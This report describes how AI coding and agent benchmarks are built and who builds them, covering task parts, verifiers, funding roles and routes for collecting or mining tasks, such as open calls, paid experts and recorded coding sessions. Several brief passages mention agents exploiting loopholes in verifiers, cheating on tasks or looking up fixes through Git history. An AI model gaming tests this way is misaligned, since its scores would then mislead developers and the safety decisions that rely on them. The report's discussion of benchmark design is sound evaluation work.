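# Community-built and lab-built AI benchmarks: who sets the tasks, where they come from and what they represent

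## What a benchmark task is and who has a hand in it

An AI benchmark is a collection of tasks that researchers and companies use to score AI models, either to compare them or to track progress over time. Until about 2023, most coding benchmarks consisted of short, self-contained problems. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SWE-bench* that a few lines of code could solve most of these, and offered 2,294 problems from real software projects instead. More realistic benchmarks like this one now dominate the measurement of AI coding. They are made by university groups, open communities, AI companies, and firms that sell data or tools to AI companies. The makers decide which tasks go in and what counts as success, so understanding a score requires knowing something about who made the benchmark and what a single task consists of.

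### The parts of a task

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark for AI systems that work through a terminal, the text window in which a user types commands to a computer. One of its smallest tasks is called hello-world, and *Terminal-Bench Task Design*, a documentation page, lists the task's files. Four parts of the task matter here.

- The **instruction** tells the model to create a file at a given location and write "Hello, world!" in it.
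- The **environment** is the computer system in which the model works. Here it is a container, a walled-off space on a computer with its own files and programs, which starts in the same state on every run. Most benchmark makers build theirs with a tool named Docker.
- The **verifier** decides whether the result passes. For hello-world it is a short set of automatic tests.
- The **reference solution** is a known correct answer, in this case a script that creates the file. The makers can run it to confirm that someone can solve the task and that the verifier accepts a right answer.

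Tasks drawn from real software work have the same parts, though nobody wrote them for a benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues took theirs from GitHub, a site where programmers keep a project's code in a repository. Users report bugs there as "issues", and programmers propose fixes as "pull requests", which the project's maintainers can merge into the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one case from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The text of that report is the instruction. The environment holds SymPy's code from before the fix, and the reference solution is the change the maintainers merged.

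The verifier for the SymPy task comes from the same pull request. It contains a test that runs kernS on the expression that triggered the bug and checks that it returns the correct expression. This test fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. Other tests, which already passed before the fix, check that the model's change has not broken anything else. The median SWE-bench task has 51 of these. The model gets the bug report and the code but not the tests, and its change counts only if it passes every test.

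Because the tests stay hidden, what they check matters a great deal. Another SWE-bench task, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's username check accepted names that ended in an invisible line break, and the merged fix replaced the final symbol in two text patterns. A separate check for the line break would work just as well, and a good verifier would pass it. Pash (2025), in *Hard-Won Lessons from Building Effective AI Coding Agents*, compares such a verifier to a kettle's whistle, which signals that the water has boiled, whichever stove was used. A test that the burner was on high would fail people who boiled the water on low. A verifier makes a **false rejection** when it fails a correct solution, and a **false acceptance** when it passes a wrong or incomplete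 one.

Some benchmarks use a rubric as the verifier instead of automatic tests. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or another model applies. Some benchmarks combine a rubric with tests.

### Agents and pass rates

A language model only produces text, so even for the hello-world task another program has to pass its commands to the terminal and return the output. An **agent** is a model together with the software that lets it run commands, edit files or use other tools. Developers often call that software a scaffold or a harness. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. In 2024 OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's published results on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. Stronger models may need less help from the scaffold, but leaderboards still list both. The top results on Terminal-Bench 3.0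 are GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, at 34.4%, and Fable 5 in Claude Code, at 33.8%.

To compare only the models, an evaluator has to run them all with the same software. The makers of Terminal-Bench wrote a deliberately plain agent for this purpose, Terminus, which gives every model a terminal session to type into and no other tool. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model it tests with a later version of Terminus for the same reason.

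The percentages are **pass rates**, the share of tasks or attempts that the verifier accepts. In the original SWE-bench tests, the best model, Claude 2, had a pass rate of 1.96%. A pass rate depends as much on the tasks as on the model. Fable 5 scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, which has harder tasks from a wider range of work. The ranking of models can also change between versions. Grok 4.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on the older version (79.3% to 78.9%) but lower on the newer one (17.8% to 21.1%). The first gap is small enough to be noise, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal, but a buyer who saw only the older results would have had no reason to prefer Opus.

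### Four roles behind every benchmark

People usually sort benchmarks by who built them. A **community-built** benchmark takes its tasks largely from outside contributors through an open process. Terminal-Bench is the main example among coding benchmarks. A **lab-built** benchmark, such as OpenAI's test of professional work, GDPval, comes from a company that develops AI models and writes, commissions or curates the tasks. A **vendor-built** benchmark comes from a company that sells training data, evaluations or AI tools. Examples are Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, from the data company Scale AI, and FrontierCode, from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). In an **academic** benchmark, university researchers design the collection and decide what enters it, as a group at Princeton and Chicago did with SWE-bench.

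The labels "community-built" and "lab-built" each cover four jobs that different people can do: proposing tasks, choosing which to include, paying for the work, and running the models and publishing the scores.

The people who propose tasks limit what a benchmark can contain. The original SWE-bench drew its tasks from twelve Python projects, so even careful selection could not have given it tasks in other programming languages.

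Choosing which tasks to admit can change scores a lot even when the models stay the same. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen SWE-bench tasks for vague instructions and unfair tests, and kept 500. GPT-4o's best pass rate was 16% on the full set and 33.2% on the 500. Part of that rise could come from a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose within difficulty bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the screening removed impossible tasks rather than merely hard ones.

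The funder's influence is harder to see in a benchmark score. The funder's budget determines how many hours go into each task and whether anyone is available to fix it a year later. The funder may also sell one of the models being tested.

Two organisations can run models on the same 500-task benchmark and measure slightly different things. The research institute Epoch AI leaves 16 tasks out of *SWE-bench Verified* because they do not run reliably on its machines. It notes that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Sonnet 3.7, though later Anthropic releases used all 500. A model that passes 75% of 477 tasks would score about 71.5% if the 23 missing tasks counted as failures, a bigger difference than many of the gaps that companies advertise.

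The table below places seven benchmarks by the four roles. "Presumably" marks a payer inferred from who organised the work.

| Benchmark | Who proposes tasks | Who admits them | Who pays | Who runs and publishes scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Nobody on purpose: GitHub users' bug reports and merged fixes | Researchers at Princeton and Chicago, by automatic filter | A US science grant and an Oracle award at first; later supporters include OpenAI and Anthropic | Outside developers submit results; the SWE-bench team keeps the leaderboard |
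| SWE-bench Verified | The same GitHub material | OpenAI and its reviewers, with the SWE-bench authors | Presumably OpenAI | The SWE-bench team, model developers, Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Pro | Nobody on purpose: public projects' code histories, plus private code from startups | Scale AI, with professional engineers | Presumably Scale AI | Scale AI, on its own leaderboards; also outside groups |
| Terminal-Bench | Outside contributors | The project's reviewers and senior reviewers | Sponsors, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | The Terminal-Bench team, with grants from AI companies and the Laude Institute |
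| cline-bench | Users of the Cline coding agent who opt in | Cline | Cline, with a $1 million commitment to open-source maintainers | Anyone who runs the open tasks |
| GDPval | Experts in each field, in private | OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI | Trained reviewers grade the work; OpenAI publishes |
| FrontierCode | Maintainers of open-source projects | Cognition's researchers | Presumably Cognition | Cognition, which keeps the tasks private |

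Most of the rows mix more than one origin. Academics collected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified from programmers' everyday work, and OpenAI, whose own models the benchmark would score, then made a second selection from them. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it worked with the original authors and released its reviewers' judgments on the tasks, so outsiders can check the selection, which they cannot do when a benchmark's tasks stay private.

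Terminal-Bench is mixed in another way. The project works in the open, and more than 100 contributors and reviewers took part in version 3.0, but its sponsors include the companies whose models top its leaderboard. Terminal-Bench acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI helped fund the leaderboard runs for version 4.0, released in August 2026. SWE-bench also thanks OpenAI and Anthropic for support. So neither of the two best-known community or academic benchmarks is free of the labs' money. They differ from lab-built benchmarks in who chooses the tasks and how much of that choice outsiders can watch.

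Cline and Cognition both rely on people outside the company for their benchmark tasks. Cline describes cline-bench as a set of tasks from its users' actual coding sessions. The company picks the suitable ones, and Pash, its head of AI, promised that the tasks would stay free and open. That puts cline-bench somewhere between community-built and vendor-built. For Cognition's FrontierCode, respected open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours writing each task and defined what good work means in their own projects. But a Cognition researcher has the final say on every task, and the company does not currently plan to release them, because it wants to keep the answers out of training data. That may well be a sound reason, but Cognition's control makes FrontierCode a vendor-built benchmark with expert authors.

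### Why the choice of tasks matters

Developers try to improve their models' scores on the tests they expect others to look at. Pash goes further and argues that benchmarks determine what the leading models learn to do next. This claim is worth taking seriously because benchmark tasks can also be used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward when it succeeds. This requires an environment, an instruction and a verifier, which a benchmark task already has. During training, a developer uses the score to adjust the model, rather than only recording it as an evaluator would. Pash, who gave the talk to launch a benchmark, also said that every recent jump in reasoning came from a benchmark, but offered no data for this claim.

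Smaller cases support the idea better. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a study of how to prepare training data for terminal work, judges data mainly by whether they raise scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Cline reports that its staff ran its agent on 89 coding tasks over a weekend, diagnosed every failure and shipped fixes that raised the score from 47% to 57%. The fixes helped Cline's customers if those tasks resemble their daily work, but otherwise some of the effort improved only the test score.

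Benchmark scores also affect safety decisions. In 2024 OpenAI adopted SWE-bench as one of its measures under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, because a model that can do software work unaided might also act on its own in harmful ways. Wrongly rejecting a correct solution can make a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that benchmark results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed results can distort both a model's safety case and research priorities. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then retracted that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken.

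How far readers can rely on a score therefore depends on three questions. Are the tasks sound, so that correct work passes and wrong work fails? Do they represent the kind of work they are meant to measure? And can outsiders trust the makers to keep the tasks sound and representative, even as answers leak and the makers' own interests change?

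## Collecting tasks from volunteers and paid experts

The most direct way to get benchmark tasks is to ask people for them. The Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench) was an early large-scale attempt. Researchers at 132 institutions released it in 2022. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, they wanted tasks that people do well and the language models of the time did badly, and they used ten criteria to pick more than 200.

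BIG-bench took its procedure for collecting tasks from open-source software. Contributors submitted tasks as pull requests to a public Google repository, and other people discussed them in the comments. Among the early submissions listed by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, two tasks about atoms and the periodic table received 15 comments, and a test of gender sensitivity in Chinese received 12. Someone who had no time to build a task could post just an idea.

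A planning committee would probably not have put those subjects side by side. An open call is appealing because it brings in problems the organisers would not have thought of, but they also have to work with whatever people send. This matters more for agent benchmarks, because a usable task requires someone to build an environment, a verifier and a reference solution, which is much more work than writing a question and an answer.

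### Terminal-Bench's open calls

At first, Terminal-Bench offered its volunteers co-authorship of the project's research paper. Under the early rules on its *Contributing* page, an accepted task earned two points, and a contributor with six points was eligible. Three tasks were therefore enough, as was one adapter, which is software that lets Terminal-Bench users run another benchmark's tasks. The team would also consider anyone who had spent at least 15 hours on engineering work, which suggests that it valued a task at roughly five hours. The project leads had the final say on who became an author and in what order.

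In its rules, the team asked contributors for problems they had personally struggled with, for an hour or two or even for days, and gave examples of tasks it would turn down. It would reject common jobs such as changing file permissions because agents could already handle them. Asking for today's *New York Times* headline fails because the right answer changes daily. Drawing the first two levels of a Sierpinski triangle, a pattern of nested triangles, in a text editor is hard to check because the instruction doesn't specify which characters to use or how large the triangles should be.

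Terminal-Bench opened the call for version 3.0 on 5 March 2026, with stricter requirements. The goal was 100 varied tasks, of which the best models at release would solve at most 30%. Each had to be "real compensated computer work", meaning work someone would be paid to do. Terminal-Bench suggested three ways to make tasks harder: work that lasts several days, environments with many connected services or databases, and problems that need specialist knowledge.

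Contributors to 3.0 also had to get an idea approved before building the task. They read the rubric for proposals and posted their idea on GitHub or the chat service Discord. Once a maintainer approved it, they wrote the task and submitted it for detailed review. This order can keep volunteers from working for days on an unsuitable task. Terminal-Bench-Science, a sister project for the natural sciences, has a similar process, with a proposal form, a public board and automatic review summaries.

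The call fell somewhat short of both targets. Terminal-Bench released 74 tasks in July 2026, fewer than it had sought even though several data companies helped. The best model solved 34.4% of them. Contributors can only try their tasks on the models available while they write, so newer models may partly explain why the tasks were easier than intended. Terminal-Bench labelled the release an alpha version and said it would keep adding, removing and updating tasks. It was still asking for harder and more varied tasks when it released version 4.0.

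The reward also changed between the two calls. For 3.0, one accepted task was enough for an acknowledgement, and the team promised to list individuals and organisations together, ordered by number of accepted tasks. This is a weaker incentive than the earlier offer for a graduate student who wants a publication, but a stronger one for a company that wants to top the contributor list of a well-known benchmark.

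The share of submissions that fail is harder to determine. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) analyses an archive of 1,081 pull requests from the project, of which 555, about half, closed without being merged. This isn't a clean rejection rate, because people also use pull requests for repairs and may open more than one for the same task. Testing the archive's 639 scored tasks with agents cost $105,933, or about $166 per task, not counting anyone's time.

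### How SkillsBench and AcademiClaw filtered submissions

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents do better when they have "Skills", folders of instructions, scripts and reference material that they can consult while working. Its contributor community has 1,400 members. The organisers interviewed and signed up more than 200 people as task authors, and 142 contributors submitted 400 candidate tasks. The current benchmark contains 87 tasks, about one in five of those submitted.

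Each candidate went through four automatic checks before a person looked at it:

- The task had all its required files in the right structure.
- The reference solution ran and passed the verifier.
- A human had written the instruction, according to an AI-text detector and a human label.
- The Skills did not give away the answer, for instance by containing expected outputs or the exact commands of the reference solution.

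A maintainer then spent at least 30 minutes on each task that passed. The organisers also turned down classroom exercises, made-up scenarios and toy datasets.

The rule on human-written instructions allowed contributors to polish the wording with a language model, as long as a person was responsible for the final version. Terminal-Bench had a similar policy because its organisers worried that heavy use of coding assistants would produce tasks that are artificially easy for the models behind those assistants. They wanted people to write the descriptions and solutions, but allowed AI-generated code elsewhere if a human checked it.

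Bercovich (2026) gives a different reason in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*. After more than a year of writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich lists AI-generated instructions among the common faults and traces them to habit: "Most people write benchmark tasks the way they write prompts." A prompt is supposed to help the agent succeed, so it contains hints and step-by-step guidance that a test should leave out. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on the organisers' experience rather than on a comparison of human-written and AI-written tasks. SkillsBench's claim that all its instructions are human-written also depends on the accuracy of the detector and the labels.

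SkillsBench also rejected tasks on which agents did about equally well with and without Skills, because such tasks carried little signal. On the 87 tasks that remained, Li and colleagues found that Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Some of that gain must come from the selection, since dropping tasks where Skills made no difference raises the average gain. The result is useful for comparing models on these tasks, but it probably overstates how much Skills would help on a randomly chosen piece of work.

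For *AcademiClaw*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked undergraduates for problems from their own coursework, research, competitions and personal projects. Students had to have tried each problem with at least one mainstream AI agent and found that the agent failed or needed a lot of back-and-forth. They sent in 230 tasks, each with a prompt, any necessary files and a scoring script.

Expert reviewers kept 80 of the submitted tasks, or 35%. They checked whether the prompt was clear, whether the scoring was correct and gave the same result each time, whether the difficulty was reasonable, and whether any one field dominated the collection. Then they ran an agent on each remaining task to make sure the whole process worked. The collection includes a calculator for the Japanese form of mahjong, a choreography task set to a funk track, and a task adapting classical Chinese poetry into modern song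 lyrics. Researchers designing an agent benchmark themselves would be unlikely to think of all three.

Requiring a failed attempt is a simple way to screen out easy tasks, but the best model still passed 55% of the final set. The students may have used weaker agents or written worse prompts than Lu and colleagues did, and a problem also qualified if an agent solved it after a long exchange. A student's bad experience with an agent can help identify a hard task, but it can't replace running the task on current models.

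### Paying experts

Volunteers submit tasks that interest them, so gaps in a collection are hard to fill. An organiser with a budget can list the work it wants to measure and hire people to write tasks for each item. OpenAI did this for GDPval, whose tasks include legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector they took the roughly five mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. They had GPT-4o classify every duty listed for an occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its duties were digital, with more weight on duties that are important, relevant and frequent. OpenAI collected 30 tasks for each of the 44 selected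 occupations, or 1,320 in total.

The experts needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants. Each expert wrote a request that a manager or client might make, attached any files it needed, and supplied a finished piece of work as the answer.

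OpenAI's models then screened the tasks for problems, such as requests that seemed to take only five minutes. The experts could ignore this feedback, since the models make mistakes. Each task had at least three reviewers and an average of five. A generalist checked that the task met the project's rules, someone from the same occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it, and a third reviewer worked with its author until the task was good enough. OpenAI's researchers had first read all the tasks to find the best authors, whom they trained as reviewers.

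Even so, the experts who later graded the work rated 8.4% of the tasks as underspecified. Some vagueness is realistic, because managers also give vague instructions. But five rounds of review left some requests unclear, and a project with one 30-minute review will probably leave more.

Agents' Last Exam combines outside submissions with commissioned work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a team led by the University of California, Berkeley, worked with more than 250 experts and collected the tasks in five stages.

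1. An advisory committee helps recruit specialists in each field.
2. The specialist uploads a past project that took days or weeks, with its input files, the software used, the finished product and a way to judge the result. AI tools on the website help fill in what is missing.
3. Reviewers accept the proposal or send it back for revision, much as an academic conference does with papers.
4. Engineers turn the proposal into a working task and try it out. If they find a gap, the system emails the specialist.
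5. A committee of experts checks that the reference answer is correct, that the scoring is neither too strict nor too loose, and that the task contains enough information to solve it.

The specialists therefore don't have to know how to build a software environment. Lacking that skill is probably the main obstacle for a film editor or a structural biologist who wants to contribute to Terminal-Bench. The reviewers want whole pieces of work, so they would reject "apply a color filter" in a video program as too small, but accept moving a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours.

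The collection had 1,490 task instances when Sun and colleagues described it, of which 960 came from outside submissions and 530 were commissioned. A final check was still pending for 323 of the 1,490, so 1,167 were finished. An instance is one runnable case, and several can share the same workflow with different inputs, so there are fewer distinct kinds of work than instances.

### Why OSWorld 2.0 relied on a small team

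OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on long jobs in ordinary desktop software, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. Its makers tried several ways of getting tasks from outsiders, but about 90% of the final 108 tasks came from a small group of annotators they had trained. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, gives frank reasons for this.

Questionnaires were quick to send out but produced few usable tasks. Each one asked people to describe a task, provide the input files and specify the expected result. Respondents found it hard to judge how complex the task should be. They also left out context that seemed obvious to them and rarely answered follow-up questions. Interviews with practitioners worked much better but took too long to do in large numbers.

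The team also asked a language model for ideas. It produced plenty, but the input files were unrealistic and many tasks were unrelated steps strung together. The model's designs often didn't allow for alternative correct solutions and left loopholes that an agent could exploit. The team continued to use the model, but only for inspiration.

The in-house annotators had a different weakness. They learned each field from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and practice with the software, and took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own work experience. Someone who has learned accounting software this way can build a coherent task but may not know which parts of the job accountants find hard. The advantage was that one person handled a task from the first idea to the scoring code. A second annotator checked the draft, and two other people later completed the finished task. When a task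 has dozens of dependent steps, having one person build all of it may matter more than professional experience.

The most likely reason for the poor results of OSWorld's questionnaires is that respondents did not have to do anything more after filling in a form, not that outside experts cannot write good tasks. The questionnaire asked for nearly the same things as the Agents' Last Exam website. But Sun and colleagues asked for finished projects, so specialists did not have to guess how complex a task should be, and their reviewers and engineers kept going back to the specialists with questions. OpenAI paid its experts and had reviewers work with them through several drafts. This explanation is inferred from three quite different projects, but it fits the one the OSWorld team gives.

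### Comparing the routes

The table compares six projects. Their acceptance figures don't all measure the same thing. For example, GDPval's figure is for applicants and SkillsBench's is for tasks.

| Project | Route | What got through | Effort per task | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Open call, with authorship or public credit | About half of 1,081 pull requests closed without merging | Roughly 5 hours implied by the early rules; likely far more for version 3.0 | Developers, researchers and data vendors |
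| SkillsBench | Open call, with interviews for authors | 87 of 400 tasks (22%) | Writing time, plus at least 30 minutes of human review | Mostly researchers and engineers |
| AcademiClaw | Call to students | 80 of 230 tasks (35%) | Student writes the task and scoring script; experts review and run it | Undergraduates |
| GDPval | Paid experts | Fewer than 10% of applicants | Writing time, plus five reviews on average | Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience |
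| Agents' Last Exam | Expert submissions and commissions | 1,167 of 1,490 instances finished, the rest pending | Expert supplies a past project; engineers build the task | Many academics, some people from industry |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Small trained team | The team wrote about 90% of 108 tasks | One person builds it; at least three others check or solve it | In-house annotators |

AcademiClaw kept a larger share of its submissions than SkillsBench, but that does not mean its submissions were better. It asked students to test their problems first, which would have removed many weak candidates before they were counted.

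The biggest difference in the table is in writing time. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) puts the total for Terminal-Bench at thousands of hours for hundreds of tasks, including reviews, which suggests an average of at least several hours each. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks spent more than 40 hours on each. Turing, a data company that contributed to Terminal-Bench 3.0, found that checking a task costs more than building it. Checking includes running strong models on the task, looking for ways to cheat, and having people review the instructions and tests. Anyone planning an open call should therefore budget for reviewers first, since more submissions only help if someone has time to check them.

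### What each reward attracts

None of these projects issued the same call for tasks with different rewards, so most claims about incentives are inferences. The evidence about who took part is better.

Offering authorship should appeal most to people whose careers depend on publications. Agents' Last Exam, which names its data contributors on the paper, fits this. Most of their institutions are universities, and two are high schools. Many academics do the professional work in question, so this doesn't make their tasks unrealistic. But a practising accountant or film editor gains little from being named on a computer science paper, so the call for tasks may miss people like them. The team's academic contacts could explain the number of universities just as well.

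**Prizes** let an organiser pay only for the work it wants. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, announced bounties for task ideas, detailed specifications and finished tasks. It wanted tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than twenty. In March 2024 it marked the announcement as out of date and referred readers to its guide for task developers for current bounty information. Separate rewards for ideas let people contribute without programming, but a prize for finished tasks shifts the risk to contributors, who may work for days and receive nothing. This probably favours people who have spare time or have already built a task.

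Paying contributors gives an organiser the most control over who writes the tasks and what the tasks cover. GDPval's even spread of 30 tasks per occupation would be hard to get from volunteers. Organisers can also reasonably ask paid experts to revise a task several times. But they can't easily buy access to an employer's confidential files. The OSWorld team notes that companies rarely share complete workflows because these contain sensitive data or depend on in-house tools. Paid experts may also learn to write what reviewers approve, although there is no evidence on whether this happened with GDPval.

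Publicity has become a strong reason for companies that sell training data to contribute tasks. In its post on Terminal-Bench 3.0, Scale AI says it contributed more tasks to the launch set than any other organisation. Most of them were scientific workflows, and the rest covered finance and systems. The post ends by offering potential customers sample tasks, and Turing's post ends in much the same way. Snorkel AI, another data company, describes itself as one of the top outside contributors to Terminal-Bench 2.0.

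These companies have good reason to submit careful work because their tasks serve as advertisements. They can also afford to hire specialists whom an open call would never reach, and Terminal-Bench 3.0 would probably have been smaller and narrower without them. But a vendor will tend to choose fields in which it has experts to offer and customers to win. If it also sells similar tasks to AI companies for training, those companies' models could have an advantage on its part of the benchmark. This has not been shown, but it would be easier to assess if benchmarks published separate scores for each contributor's tasks. Ranking contributors by the number of accepted tasks further encourages volume, and a company with many paid staff will nearly always produce more than an individual.

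Most of these projects also ask for tasks that current models fail, but the easiest way to make such a task is to make it unclear or broken. Bercovich's list of common faults includes "clerical difficulty", which comes from fussy details rather than from the problem itself. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* identifies 125 tasks in the Terminal-Bench archive on which every attempt failed. A check of the reasons for failure left only 78 as credible examples of work that the models could not do.

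## Turning existing software work into tasks

Programmers routinely leave records of finished work, such as merged code changes, conversations with coding agents and recordings of terminal sessions. A benchmark maker can turn one of these records into a task, called a **mined task**, instead of asking someone to write one. People who try to write a hard task sometimes write an impossible one. This is less likely with a mined task, because it usually starts from work that somebody finished. But few records contain all four parts of a task, so the maker usually has to reconstruct whatever is missing.

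### Merged code changes

A merged pull request comes closest to a complete task, because it often links a bug report to a fix and a test. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from such pull requests in three steps.

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects.
2. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests.
3. They ran the tests on the code before and after each change. A pull request stayed in only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the software installed and ran properly.

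The filtering left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests. Running the tests before and after each fix separated those that check for the fix from regression tests, which passed both times. A model has to pass both kinds. Nobody read the individual tasks before release, which made the method easy to scale but let through vague bug reports and unfair tests.

Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplied 850 of the SWE-bench tasks (37%), and SymPy, an algebra library, supplied 386, so more than half of a SWE-bench score comes from these two projects. The other ten are scikit-learn (229), Sphinx (187), Matplotlib (184), pytest (119), xarray (110), Astropy (95), Pylint (57), Requests (44), seaborn (22) and Flask (11). The proportions depend on how many pull requests a project receives and how consistently its maintainers link a fix to an issue and add a test, and nobody set them deliberately.

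Later collections use the same kind of record but are more varied. SWE-bench now also offers 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages, and 480 tasks whose bug reports include images or other visual elements. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of them are public. The public tasks are in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety. They come from only 11 projects, one fewer than in the original SWE-bench, because Scale AI withholds the tasks from the other 30 to keep answers from leaking. But no project supplies more than 100 tasks, so none dominates the way Django does in the original.

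SWE-bench Pro also differs in how much people edited the tasks. Scale AI left out changes of ten lines or fewer, and the average reference solution changes about 107 lines across four files. For each task, its staff turned the original material into a clearer problem statement and added a list of requirements. Where the tests call a particular function or class, the staff also gave its name, since a model could otherwise write correct code and fail for choosing a different name. Providing these names makes the tests fairer but reveals part of the design, which a programmer fixing a real issue would have to work out.

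### Users' coding sessions

A merged change contains the programmer's solution but little about how they reached it. Conversations with a coding agent show more of the process, including the user's corrections when the agent goes wrong. Cline-bench collects tasks from such conversations. The ideal candidate is a problem in an open-source project where a leading model gets stuck and a user who has opted in steps in to fix it. Contributors can also submit tasks by hand, according to FAUN.dev's *Real Repos, Real Tasks, Real Stakes*, a summary of the November 2025 launch. Cline set aside $1 million for open-source maintainers, in the form of credits for its own product.

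Pash describes the work in two phases. In the first, several AI agents check the candidate sessions in parallel.

- **Origin:** the repository exists, it is open source, and the version of the code from which the user started is still available.
- **Journey:** the agents read the first request and the follow-up messages to work out what the user was trying to do.
- **Outcome:** a later saved change or pull request contains the actual fix.

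The agents also run a quick check to reject sessions with a trivial task, a generic request to build a new web app from scratch, or no reliable start or end state.

In the second phase, the builder reconstructs the project as it was before and after the work, and confirms that the bug and the fix both exist. The builder notes every dependency and obstacle and packages the result in a Docker container. The builder leaves out Git, the program that stores a project's history, because an agent could use it to look up the fix.

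The last step is to write the verifier. It should check only the outcome, like the whistle in Pash's kettle comparison. But an agent that writes tests by studying a successful session can easily mistake the details of that session for requirements.

Pash spent about sixteen hours on the first environment and reports that the process later took less than twenty minutes per task. That is at least 48 times faster, but the comparison is rough because first attempts are usually slow and Pash does not separate a person's working time from the time agents spend running. It would be more useful to know how many of the tasks made this quickly were sound.

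Cline-bench may have stalled, although the evidence is indirect. At launch, Cline promised a first batch of tasks within weeks. Its GitHub page lists a public cline-bench repository but doesn't say how many tasks have been released. Khan's *Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway* (2026) describes what is apparently the same effort, in which Cline offered users money for examples of their work and spent a lot of time cleaning them up by hand. The company began using Terminal-Bench during this work. A later Cline post, *Open-sourcing evals for open-weight agents*, explains how the company tests its agent on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and does not mention cline-bench. If Cline had a large, working set of tasks from its own users, it would presumably test its agent on them. Pash has since moved to OpenAI to work on its coding agent, Codex, according to *Nik Pash*, a speaker profile from AI Engineer.

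*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SessionFarmer, the best-documented attempt to mine coding sessions, built at ShanghaiTech University and ByteDance. The system first finds where each task begins and ends. The logs link each saved change to every conversation that was open at the time, including side questions unrelated to the code. A developer may also plan a feature in one conversation and build it in another. SessionFarmer uses a language model to discard the unrelated conversations and group the rest into "episodes", each with a single goal.

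Lu and colleagues grouped a public dataset of 5,851 sessions into 2,708 clusters of related work. Only 338 episodes from these clusters were suitable, and 242 of those became finished tasks, drawn from 61 repositories in 14 programming languages. SessionFarmer excludes work that needs outside credentials or special hardware, and any episode with fewer than 100 lines of changes outside the tests. The line minimum removes trivial edits, but it must also remove many ordinary bug fixes, so the collection leans towards larger pieces of work.

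### Terminal recordings

Asciinema is a website where people share recordings of their terminal sessions. Each recording has a text transcript with every command and the computer's response. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 80,870 of these recordings for *TerminalWorld* and used AI models to turn them into tasks.

A transcript records what someone typed, including typos and failed attempts, but not the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, infers the goal from the transcript, title and description, and writes an instruction that describes the desired final state without naming any commands. It also extracts a clean script as the reference solution. A coding agent then builds the environment and writes the tests. The table shows how many items remained after each stage.

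| Stage | Items left | Share of previous stage | What the stage removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect recordings | 80,870 | | |
| Filter recordings | 9,492 | 11.7% | Trivial or sensitive recordings, full-screen programs, aimless sessions, work that a container can't reproduce |
| Rebuild the environment | 5,035 | 53.0% | Recordings whose reference solution the agent could not get to run |
| Write and check tests | 1,530 | 30.4% | Tasks without a working set of tests |
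| Select and review by hand | 200 | 13.1% | Mostly tasks that the researchers did not pick |

About 1.9% of the recordings became tasks. The first filter removed 88% of all recordings. Roughly 37% were too short or contained sensitive material, and another 27% used text editors or other programs that take over the whole screen. A language model scored the remaining recordings for value, which removed a further 8%. Missing online resources ruled out less than 1%. These reasons account for about 73 of the 88 percentage points. Part of the rest is probably work that needs Windows or proprietary software, which the filter also excludes.

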